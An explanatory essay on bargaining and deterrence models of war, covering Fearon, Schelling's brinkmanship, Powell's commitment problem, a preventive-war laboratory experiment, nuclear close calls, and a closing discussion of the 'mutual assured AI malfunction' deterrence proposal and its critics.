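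A can take 0.65 and be sure of peace. If it takes 0.75, it has a 60 per cent chance of keeping that share and a 40 per cent chance of a war worth 0.55 to A, for an average of 0.67. A therefore does better on average by taking 0.75, which creates a 40 per cent chance of war even though both sides would have preferred a peaceful division.

More destructive weapons do not necessarily reduce this risk. If all the costs of war double, A can safely take 0.7 or gamble on taking 0.9, and the gamble is worth 0.74 on average. A still gambles, so the chance of war stays at 40 per cent. A has more to lose in a war, but can also take more from a reluctant B. If the costs double again, A can safely take 0.8. A reluctant B would now give up the whole prize, but the gamble is worth only 0.76 on average, so A chooses the safe option. B's extra fear of war adds little to what A can gain, because a reluctant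 B would already have given up 0.9.

B could try to prevent the war by telling A how it would respond. But a reluctant B would also claim to be resolute, since the claim might lead A to take less and B loses nothing by making it. A therefore learns nothing from the claim. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because Russia had reason to give it whether or not Russia would fight. The German foreign secretary, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

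Germany was also hiding how firmly it backed Austria's plans, so Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war. According to Fearon, the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany would have found it much harder to back down.

States also hide their strengths, because a military secret is worth less once the enemy knows it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own reformed army. Most historians of the war think Japan would have compromised if Russia had, so Japan might have prevented the war by sharing what it knew.

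Actions can be better evidence than words that a state would fight, if a reluctant state would not take them. A state might mobilise its army, station troops abroad or make a public promise that its leader could not break without political damage at home. Many of these actions are convincing because they make war more likely, so a rational state may run a real risk of war just to show that it would fight.

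### Why a costlier war can invite more challenges

In Fearon's example only one side can make a grab. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, let both sides try. Each player starts with half of a disputed territory and can either leave the border alone or challenge it by sending in troops with irrevocable orders. If neither player challenges, the border stays where it is, and if both do, they fight. If only one does, the other can either concede what the challenger demands or fight. A lone challenger may have a first-mover advantage that raises its chance of winning that fight.

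Each player knows everything about the other except how much the other would lose or gain by making a challenge, apart from the effects of any fighting. A challenger might face sanctions, for example, or its leader could gain popularity at home by looking tough.

A lone challenger does best to demand as much as the rival would concede. Suppose the territory is worth 1, the winner of a fight takes all of it, and the challenger wins 60 per cent of the time. If fighting does 0.1 of damage to each side, the rival can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from refusing, so it will concede up to 0.7. If fighting does 0.4 of damage to each side, the rival can expect nothing from refusing and will concede everything.

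The table shows how often such players would challenge and fight if each one's private cost of challenging is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.8.

| Cost of a fight to each side | Share a lone challenger gets | Chance that each player challenges | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 36% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 46% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 44% | 19% |

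As the damage from a fight rises to 0.4, fights become more common, because a successful challenge brings a larger concession. Beyond 0.4, the rival has nothing more to concede, so a further rise only makes fights worse, and players become more cautious. But the expected damage to each side is still slightly greater at 0.6 than at 0.4, because the added damage per fight outweighs the drop in how often fights happen.

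A larger first-mover advantage also makes fights more likely. If a lone challenger wins 80 per cent of the time instead of 60, the chance of a fight in the first row rises from 13 to 30 per cent.

Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this may explain why the Cold War produced so many provocations and proxy wars. During the Berlin crisis, Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that the city was not worth a war to the United States. The visitor asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union. "No", Khrushchev replied, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier." He expected that once the Soviet Union had moved, the West would have to choose between war and concession.

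In the model, a lone challenger knows exactly how much its rival will concede, so fights happen only when both sides challenge at once. Something like this happened before the war of 1962, when China and India both pushed troops into Himalayan mountains that neither had previously occupied. But a real challenger can also demand too much because, as Fearon argues, private information makes it likely to misjudge how much its rival will concede. The two models are more convincing together, since fear of a ruinous war helps explain why a state is tempted to make a demand in the first place.

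Looking ahead can make a state less willing to challenge another, because a state that loses land may try to recover it. In a numerical example from Baliga and Sjöström, two short-sighted players each challenge with 20 per cent probability, so both challenge, and therefore fight, 4 per cent of the time. If the same players care as much about a second round as about the first, neither challenges in the first. This restraint depends on both sides starting with a fair share, because a strong state that holds very little may still find a challenge worthwhile.

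### When firmness deters and when it provokes

Economists call the two sides' actions *strategic complements* if each side has more reason to be aggressive when the other is likely to be, as in the stag hunt. They call the actions *strategic substitutes* if each side has less reason to be aggressive in that case, as in chicken.

The losses from fighting can determine whether one side's aggression encourages or discourages the other's. Suppose each player values its own half of the territory at 3 per unit and the rival's half at 1, and a lone challenger wins 90 per cent of fights. If a fight causes losses of 0.1, challenging a passive rival gains a player 0.47. Challenging an aggressive rival saves the player 0.8, because the alternative is to concede almost everything, so each side's aggression encourages the other's. If the losses are 0.6, a challenge gains 0.5 against a passive rival but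 saves only 0.4 against an aggressive one, so each side's aggression discourages the other's.

More generally, Baliga and Sjöström find that aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other (strategic complements) when fighting does fairly little damage, the first mover has a large advantage, and players care more about keeping their own land than about taking the rival's. When fighting is very destructive, they find that one side's aggression makes the other more likely to back down (strategic substitutes), which fits the common description of the Cold War as a series of games of chicken.

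That last result depends on players being able to concede. A player in this game who has not made a challenge can always avoid a fight by conceding, but a country under surprise missile attack cannot. Baliga and Sjöström note that if players feared surprise attacks instead of challenges, heavy losses from conflict and a large first-mover advantage could make their actions strategic complements, meaning that each side has more reason to attack the more it expects an attack. The harsh stag hunt with payoffs of −10 and −20 is an example.

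In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could be driven to war because each one's fear of what the other fears multiplies a small initial chance of attack. Baliga and Sjöström recall two stories he used later. In one, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both may want the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to. In the other, two people haggle over a house by post. Each can win by committing first to a final price, but if their letters cross, they have committed to different prices and there is no sale.

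The householder and the burglar need reassurance, whereas a haggler who reassures the other side invites a worse offer. In earlier work, Baliga and Sjöström found that outside extremists can start a conflict between frightened rivals by spreading alarm. When each side is counting on the other to yield, alarm does not start a conflict, but outside pacifists can prevent one by persuading one side to back down.

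A government that misjudges its rival's motives can make war more likely with a policy that seems sensible. It might show firmness to a rival who is already afraid, or offer reassurance to one who is probing for weakness. A frightened rival and an ambitious one can look alike, since both arm and claim self-defence. Both motives can also appear in a single crisis, as when a state makes a demand expecting its rival to yield, then begins to fear an attack when the rival mobilises instead.

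A missile shield shows how much the diagnosis matters. In the first-strike model, a shield can tempt its owner to attack. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, it can also discourage the rival, because an owner with less to fear from war will concede less. But if the shield made war much less destructive, it could turn substitutes into complements, and both sides would then need reassurance more than displays of resolve.

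### The threat that leaves something to chance

If a rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons, a threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A threat to do something that might start a war by accident is easier to believe. Schelling (1980) named this idea in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A state might send its warships to confront the rival's, or put its bombers on alert. Neither side intends a nuclear war, but as long as the confrontation lasts, a misread order or a faulty radar could start one. Brinkmanship means using this shared risk to make the other side give way.

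How much risk is worth running depends on the stake and the possible loss. Suppose a leader would gain 10, compared with backing down, if the rival yields, and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Standing firm with a risk *r* of war is worthwhile if

(1 − *r*) × 10 > *r* × 1,000.

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 10/1,010, or just under 1 per cent. If the loss from war were 100,000, it would fall to about 0.01 per cent. A greater loss lowers the highest acceptable risk, but never to zero as long as the loss is finite and the stake is worth something. At the highest acceptable risk, the expected loss is about 10 in both cases. Such a leader would run smaller risks if weapons were more destructive, but the expected loss from those risks would be about the same.

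Everyone else faces more danger if the leader counts only part of the damage. If a nuclear war would do 1,000,000 units of damage to the world, a leader who counts only 1,000 of them will still accept a risk of nearly 1 per cent to win a stake of 10 for one government. The world then bears an expected loss of nearly 10,000. The danger also builds up over repeated crises. If each crisis carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of at least one such war in 50 crises is about 40 per cent.

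If the rival has 20 at stake and would also lose 1,000 in a war, it will accept a risk of nearly 2 per cent. If both sides knew this, the leader with only 10 at stake could back down at once and nobody would run any risk. But each side knows its own stake better than the other's and has reason to exaggerate it. Both may therefore keep raising the risk to find out which will yield first, and war may start before either yields.

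An August 2026 article in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, recommends Schelling's idea as an answer to doubts that the US can credibly deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The method works only if there is some real danger of losing control, or if the rival believes there is, so a state that relies on it has a reason to tolerate accident risks it could remove.

### Conventional forces under nuclear risk

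*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) finds that the risk of a conventional war turning nuclear by accident only sometimes reduces the number of soldiers a nuclear-armed state needs. In the model, a defender first chooses the strength of its conventional forces. A challenger then decides whether to try to take something the defender values, and if it tries, the defender either gives it up or fights. Neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war over it.

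Schram assumes that wars between well-matched armies last longer, and that each day of fighting brings another chance of an accident or a mistaken order. For example, suppose a war between equals lasts three months on average and nuclear war breaks out at a rate of 1 per cent per year of fighting. The chance that the war turns nuclear is then about 0.25 per cent. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the war is shorter and the chance falls to about 0.09 per cent.

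To deter the challenger, the defender must be willing to fight, and the challenger must expect to lose more from fighting than it would gain. Suppose both value the prize at 8 and each side loses 10 a year while fighting. Without nuclear weapons, the defender needs an 80 per cent chance of winning, because the challenger would risk war if the defender's chance were lower. The 1 per cent yearly rate of nuclear war, with a loss of 250 to each side, raises the expected loss from fighting to 12.5 a year. This makes the challenger easier to deter, so the defender needs only a 64 per cent chance of winning.

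If the prize is worth only 4 to each side, nuclear risk has the opposite effect. The challenger would not want a war, but it doubts that the defender would fight for something so minor. Nuclear risk raises the chance of winning that the defender needs to be willing to fight from 60 to 68 per cent, so it has to arm more heavily to deter the challenger.

Schram thinks West Germany was a case of the first kind, since both NATO and the Soviet Union valued it highly, and nuclear risk probably reduced the forces needed to defend it. Many disputes in Asia, Africa and Latin America may have been of the second kind. For example, using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam could have made the United States less willing to keep fighting there by raising the risk of a much larger war.

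A defender that could choose its own level of nuclear risk would sometimes choose more. Schram finds that when the challenger is the one who needs discouraging, a defender can spend less on soldiers by making an accidental nuclear war more likely. Brinkmanship creates the same temptation to accept danger. In Schram's model, the temptation disappears when the defender's own willingness to fight is in doubt, because the defender then does better by making its weapons safer.

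More nuclear risk makes wars rarer in the model, partly because it deters challengers and partly because defenders give in. But when a war does come, a state may use more force than it would have without nuclear weapons, to end the war before an accident happens. Schram suggests this helps explain the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when 30,000 troops surrounded Budapest and crushed the revolution in about eight days. Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans had perhaps not had time to intervene. In 2019, India ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir and sent at least 40,000 more soldiers and police there, which left Pakistan with few ways to respond.

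These cases fit the theory but do not test it because, as Schram acknowledges, governments have many reasons to end a revolt quickly. The theory also depends on time being the main source of danger. But a sudden, massive attack could make the other side believe that its nuclear weapons were the target, and a decisive opening move would then be more dangerous than a slow one. Schram leaves that possibility to later research.

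### Stable at the top, unstable below

In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what is now called the stability-instability paradox. If neither side can win a nuclear war, both may feel safer starting smaller fights, because each expects the other to stop short of using nuclear weapons. Stability at the nuclear level would then make lower levels of conflict less stable. In Baliga and Sjöström's simplified model of the same pattern, players challenge each other more often as war becomes more damaging, until the damage would be so great that they turn cautious.

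Robert Rauchhaus (2009) found support for the paradox in statistics on conflicts between pairs of states. Pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons were far less likely to fight a war, but seemed more willing to take risks in smaller disputes. Pairs with only one nuclear state were more likely to fight than pairs with none.

Bell and Miller (2015) reexamined the question with different statistical methods and found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs, and neither more nor less prone to smaller clashes. The earlier results had implied that nuclear weapons made war between such a pair about 2.7 million times less likely. Estimates this extreme can appear when a group contains no wars, because the equation that best fits the data then puts the chance of war in that group at almost zero, even if there were very few chances for one to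 happen.

Nuclear weapons may prevent war even though Bell and Miller did not detect such an effect, because a real effect is easy to miss in so few cases. The nine states that now have nuclear weapons form 36 pairs, but most, such as Britain and France, have nothing to fight about. A single war can also change the result, and researchers do not always agree on which conflicts to count as wars.

The most important disputed case is the Kargil conflict of 1999, which came a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani soldiers, whom Pakistan at first presented as local militants, crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain positions on the Indian side. India recaptured most of the heights in weeks of fighting, but ordered its forces not to cross the line. The fighting probably killed more than a thousand soldiers, a common threshold for calling a conflict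 a war.

Kargil supports both halves of the paradox. Pakistan's planners seem to have expected India to accept the loss of the heights rather than risk a larger war, and India's restraint suggests that it did fear one. But India did not accept the loss. Pakistan had misjudged what India would concede, whereas a lone challenger in Baliga and Sjöström's model is never refused because it knows what its rival will concede.

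The fighting of May 2025 went further in some ways. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan, including some in Punjab, far from the disputed territory. The two countries then fought in the air and attacked each other's military bases with drones and missiles until they agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

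The paradox could explain why both governments felt able to strike a nuclear rival and why both stopped after four days. But the same events also fit a more worrying explanation, that each crisis leads both sides to believe they can safely go a little further than last time. India kept to its own side of the line in 1999, bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019 and hit several air bases in 2025. Nobody knows where the limit is, and a state that crosses it may be unable to go back.

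### Cuba in 1962 and the false alarm of 1983

The statistics cover only wars that happened, so to judge how likely an accidental nuclear war has been, historians have to look at occasions when one might have started.

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed six days later, in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey. By the end, both leaders were trying hard to avoid war, but neither fully controlled his forces.

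On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. Another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for use and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped dissuade him. Witnesses disagree about how close the crew came to firing it.

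All this happened before any war had begun. Schram leaves the Cuban crisis out of his model for that reason, and a shorter war would not have reduced this risk. The crisis frightened both governments enough that they soon set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

The alarm of 26 September 1983 came without a confrontation over any particular demand, though relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad. Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would have involved far more missiles. He was right, as the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the light of rocket engines.

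Petrov could not have launched a missile himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and political leaders would still have had to order retaliation. How much these checks reduced the risk of war depends on whether they were independent. Suppose war requires three checks to fail and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, one alarm in 1,000 leads to war. But if one failure makes everyone more inclined to expect an attack, so that the other two checks each fail half the time, one alarm in 40 leads to war.

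A crisis tends to weaken several checks at once. Officers have less time and less sleep, and they have been told that the enemy may be about to attack. Leaders practising brinkmanship are deliberately adding to the risk at the same time. They can decide to stand firm for another day, but they cannot reliably tell whether that day adds a risk of 0.01 per cent or 5 per cent.

### What the absence of nuclear war can prove

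No two states have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949. This is good evidence against a very high risk. If the risk had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 77 years would have been less than one in 3,000. But at a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 46 per cent, and even at nearly 4 per cent a year, it would have been about one in 20. A risk of 1 per cent a year means a 63 per cent chance of at least one nuclear war in the next century.

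These figures don't account for how much the risk varied from year to year. A few weeks in 1962 may have contained more risk than whole decades since. The weapons, the governments and the number of nuclear states have also changed, so even a perfect estimate of past risk would be only a rough guide to the future.

It is just as hard to say what nuclear weapons contributed to the peace. The United States and the Soviet Union might have avoided war without them, because both remembered the Second World War and neither bordered the other's heartland. Since there was only one Cold War, comparing it with a world in which nobody had built the bomb requires a model. Schram's finding that such a world would have had more conventional wars depends on his model's assumptions.

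Survivorship may also weaken the evidence from decades of peace, because a nuclear war would have left fewer people alive to look back on it. Suppose that a safe world would have had no nuclear war by now, while a dangerous one would have had an even chance of one. Seeing peace should then double the odds that the world is safe. But suppose also that a war would have left only one person in ten alive. Averaging over both outcomes, about 91 per cent of the people now living in the dangerous world would still look back on peace. If we count this way, the peaceful record hardly helps to tell the two worlds apart.

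One reply is that being alive is evidence for the safe world, because more people would be alive in it. Including that evidence brings the odds back to two to one. Philosophers disagree about whether to include it. The disagreement matters most for a war that would kill everyone and little for one that most people would survive, since the survivors would know it had happened.

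## What happens when one side is about to pull ahead?

The models so far have mostly kept the rivals' relative strength fixed. A side that expects to fall behind has a further reason to fight, because a war today may leave it better off than the peace it would have to accept later. Political scientists call this a preventive war. Unlike a preemptive attack, it does not require fear that the rival is about to strike. It can also break out without bluffing or misjudgement, between states that know everything about each other's strength and intentions.

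### A promise the rising side cannot keep

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces such wars to a promise that the rising side cannot make believable. While it is still weak, the rising side would like to avoid war by making concessions to its stronger rival. But it can hand over only what there is to divide today. It can promise more later, but by then it will be strong enough to refuse. The declining side foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage.

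Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and one state is declining. It would win a war with probability 0.9 in the first period but only 0.1 in the second. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on, but a war in the first period destroys a tenth of the prize in both periods. Fighting in the first period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62 to the declining state.

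If the declining state keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second, the rising state will offer it only what it could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.09 to the declining state, less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

A deal that gave the declining state 1.7 over the two periods and the rising state 0.3 would be better for both than war, from which the rising state can expect only 0.18. The deal would require the rising state to hand over 0.7 in the second period, but nobody could make it hand over more than the 0.09 that would be enough to keep the peace.

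A more destructive war can make peace possible. If war destroys half the prize, fighting at once is worth 0.90 to the declining state and the best peaceful offer is worth 1.05, so it accepts its decline. The declining state switches from war to peace when war destroys about 41 per cent of the prize.

That figure depends on who gains from bargaining in the second period. Here the rising state makes the last offer and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's version the declining state makes the last offer and keeps the savings. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the declining state's best peaceful outcome is then 1.19. Peace becomes possible once war would destroy about 26 per cent of the prize.

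Whether the states fight also depends on the size of the shift. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 0.9 to 0.7, the best peaceful offer would be worth 1.63 to it, just enough to prevent a war that destroys a tenth of the prize.

To see why speed matters, we can extend the game to five periods and let war destroy half the prize. If the declining state's chance of winning drops from 0.9 to 0.1 after the first period, fighting at once is worth 2.25 to it, and the best peaceful offer is worth only 1.2. The same drop didn't lead to war when there were only two periods, because the declining state would have been weak for one period instead of four. If its chance instead falls by 0.2 each period, it can still expect 1.4 from fighting in the second period, so the rising state has to offer it at least that much. With the first period's prize added, peace is worth at least 2.4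 to the declining state, which is more than 2.25, so the two states can stay at peace until the end.

Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is the total to be divided minus what each side could secure by fighting.

He finds the same structure in preemptive attacks. A state that negotiates instead of striking first gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the rival. If each side would win 60 per cent of the wars it started and 40 per cent of those the other started, and both were very patient, no peaceful division could last unless war would destroy more than a sixth of what they were fighting over.

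Powell also disputes the idea that some prizes lead to war because nobody can divide them. Two states could draw lots for such a prize, giving each the same chance of winning as it would have in a war, and avoid the destruction of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser might not honour the result.

Better information does not solve a problem of this kind. In the 1930s, British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they became more confident that nothing they were willing to give would be enough. Powell points out that they came closer to war as their uncertainty fell.

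### Preventive war in the laboratory

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) turned this model into a game for 470 students at Nanjing Audit University in China. In each of two stages, a rising player offered a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepted or fought. A fight ended the game and cost each player 5 tokens, and the winner took all 20. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning in the first stage but only 30 per cent in the second. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average, one more than the rising player could offer in that stage.

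Most pairs changed after every round, and each session lasted 20 rounds. Each of the other versions of the game differed from this baseline in one feature.

| Version | Theory predicts | Fights in the first stage | Fights after a first offer of all ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller shift (70% to 30%) | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Binding promises | Peace | 44.3% | – |
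| Two minutes of chat | War | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same partner throughout | War | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |

Changes in the size of the shift, the power to commit and the cost of war all moved the rate of fighting in the direction the theory predicts, but the theory predicted the rate itself poorly. It predicts war every time in the baseline and never in the version with the smaller shift, but the actual rates differed by only about 16 percentage points.

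The commitment problem was clear in baseline games that reached the second stage, where rising players offered less than half a token on average. Rising players could announce a second-stage offer in advance, but declining players ignored these announcements. Many declining players still accepted ten tokens in the first stage, perhaps because they disliked the risk of fighting or thought it fair for each side to end up with half of the 20.

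Binding promises helped less than they should have. A rising player who committed to give at least 11 tokens over the two stages should always have avoided a fight, but 31.8 per cent of such offers still led to one. In 42 per cent of cases, rising players promised less than 11, and 59.8 per cent of those offers led to a fight. Rising players earned about the same with the power to commit as in the baseline, while declining players earned 11.8 tokens instead of 10.2.

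Letting the players chat cut the rate of war almost in half, even though nothing they said was binding. Many pairs agreed on an equal division, either by giving the declining player all ten tokens in the first stage or by splitting both stages evenly. Splitting both stages evenly requires the declining player to trust the rising one, and chat seems to have created some of this trust, which the theory leaves out. An even split of the first stage led to a fight 66 per cent of the time without chat, but only 31 per cent of the time with it.

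When fighting cost 9 tokens, preventive war almost disappeared in the later rounds, which supports the claim that making war more destructive deters a declining side from starting one. But Abbink and colleagues find the implication uncomfortable, because the easiest way to raise the cost of war is a massive military build-up. They also describe an earlier experiment by Dustin Tingley (2011), in which players fought more preventive wars when the future counted for more, as they should in the five-period game above.

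In all these games, a declining player who kept the peace got a poor deal at worst, but a state that expects to be conquered has much more to fear from waiting.

### When being overtaken is fatal

Suppose the declining state in the two-period game believes that its rival will destroy it after overtaking it. It counts its destruction as a loss of 10, and losing a war now would also destroy it. If war destroys half the prize, fighting now is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. Keeping the peace is worth at most 1 − 10 = −9, so the state attacks. Without this belief, the prospect of such a destructive war was enough to keep the peace. Even if war destroyed the whole prize, fighting would be worth −1, which is still far better than waiting.

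The state might start a ruinous war even if it thinks its rival is unlikely to destroy it. If it puts the chance of being destroyed at *f*, peace is worth at most 1 − 10*f*, and war is better whenever *f* is above 11 per cent.

The prospect of retaliation can still deter the declining state from attacking. Suppose a war would destroy the whole prize and be more than 90 per cent likely to destroy the attacker. Fighting would then be worse than waiting, even for a state that was certain to be destroyed later. A rising state with a secure nuclear arsenal might be able to threaten retaliation on this scale. A smaller chance of fatal retaliation is enough to deter a rival that thinks being overtaken is only somewhat likely to be fatal.

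Preventive war can tempt a state even when it is confident of deterring its rival. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States could deter the Soviet Union by always being ready to inflict the greater loss. But he feared that the cost of doing this indefinitely would lead to either war or some form of dictatorship, and that Americans might have to consider whether they owed it to future generations "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

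Powell includes the cost of arming to prevent war in a separate model. If both sides are very patient, at least one prefers war whenever it would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they must spend on arms to prevent it. For example, if two such rivals must spend 20 per cent of their resources every year to deter each other, at least one would prefer a war that destroyed 15 per cent.

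### Two nuclear programmes

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. In July 1963, President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials then studied air strikes and sabotage, but a State Department analysis concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a weapon than attack without provocation, and China carried out its first test a month later.

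This outcome fits Powell's account, because the United States would remain far stronger than China for decades and expected that it could tolerate the change. But Johnson's advisers left open the option of striking if a war with China began for some other reason.

Israel reached a different decision about Iraq. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that an Iraqi bomb would threaten Israel's existence, and Iraq could do little to retaliate. In the model, both conditions make a preventive strike more attractive.

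The attack destroyed the reactor, but Iraq could still start again. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the strike turned a hesitant effort into a determined and secret one. Iraq began working on uranium enrichment, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. It is hard to say whether Iraq would have built a weapon sooner without the attack, but after 1981 its rivals could see less of what it was doing.

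*The Armed Peace*, a draft by Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), raises a similar difficulty for the theory of preventive war in general. If states fight because power is about to shift, the fighting must stop the shift, or the same problem will return afterwards. The simplest solution is to eliminate the rival, but 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total victory. The draft models war as a series of battles, in which large and rapid shifts of power are necessary for war but not sufficient. Fighting can make peace possible by using up what the two sides would gain by continuing to fight. This would be a poor way for rivals able to destroy each other to reach peace.

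### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some researchers expect advanced AI to cause an unusually large and fast shift of power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

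States fear both that a rival will succeed in controlling a superintelligence and that it will fail. If the rival succeeded, it might invent weapons that would let it dominate everyone else, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear deterrents. If it lost control, it might endanger every state, including itself. Either way, other states could think that being overtaken would be fatal.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give a rival this power. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, and think states could make it a stable deterrent. A state would start with spying and secret sabotage, for example by having an insider corrupt a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, and finally to physical attacks.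 Hendrycks and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, and the American deliberations over China.

If every serious attempt to dominate through AI would fail, nobody would have much reason to make one. Deterring such attempts through sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack after it happens. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This approach does not require retaliation, and they think it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

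The threat depends on AI projects being easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They also consider security at most AI companies very weak. Protecting a project properly would take time and money that its developers could otherwise spend on staying ahead.

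Each side must also be able to tell what the other is doing with its hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human involvement and each generation builds the next. To stop a recursion, a rival would need to learn in time that one was under way or about to begin. The state running the project would need to know roughly what would provoke an attack. At first, both would have to rely on spying and on what they told each other. Inspections of data centres and checks on the location of chips might follow.

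### Where is the line, and who can see it?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, published an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that states would find it very hard to know when a rival's AI had reached the critical point. The two sides would have to watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, and either might attack by mistake.

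Mazarr, one of the three, later developed a different view of how the danger would arise. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through perhaps a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields. Useful discoveries would still need testing and manufacturing before they changed the balance of power. On this view, no single moment would justify an attack. David Abecassis worries instead that a recursion might take only days or weeks and be over before a rival could respond.

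Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. States could clarify their positions through talks, and a state could use minor sabotage to signal that a rival had crossed a line.

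The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. A vague threat is easier to rely on when both sides can see that the event has happened. Everyone can tell when a national grid has gone down, but it is harder to see a company automate its research, since it may do so one task at a time, in buildings where the same chips also serve ordinary customers.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has begun a recursion. Intelligence services would detect a real one 90 per cent of the time, but would raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there was none. An alarm would then be right only about a third of the time, so a state that attacked after every alarm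 would usually be attacking a rival that had not begun one.

Better inspections would reduce such mistakes, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on them. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous, but argue that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. This is a fair reply to the charge that they invented the problem, but it does not show that threatening sabotage would make mistakes less likely than promising restraint. That depends largely on whether the threat leads states to allow inspections or to hide more.

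Even if states could see exactly what their rivals were doing, that would prevent only mistakes. The commitment problem would remain if a state saw that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage and the rival could not bind itself to restraint. Inspections help with this problem only if they let the rising side prove that it has stopped advancing and give others time to act if it starts again.

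### Would the threat deter anyone?

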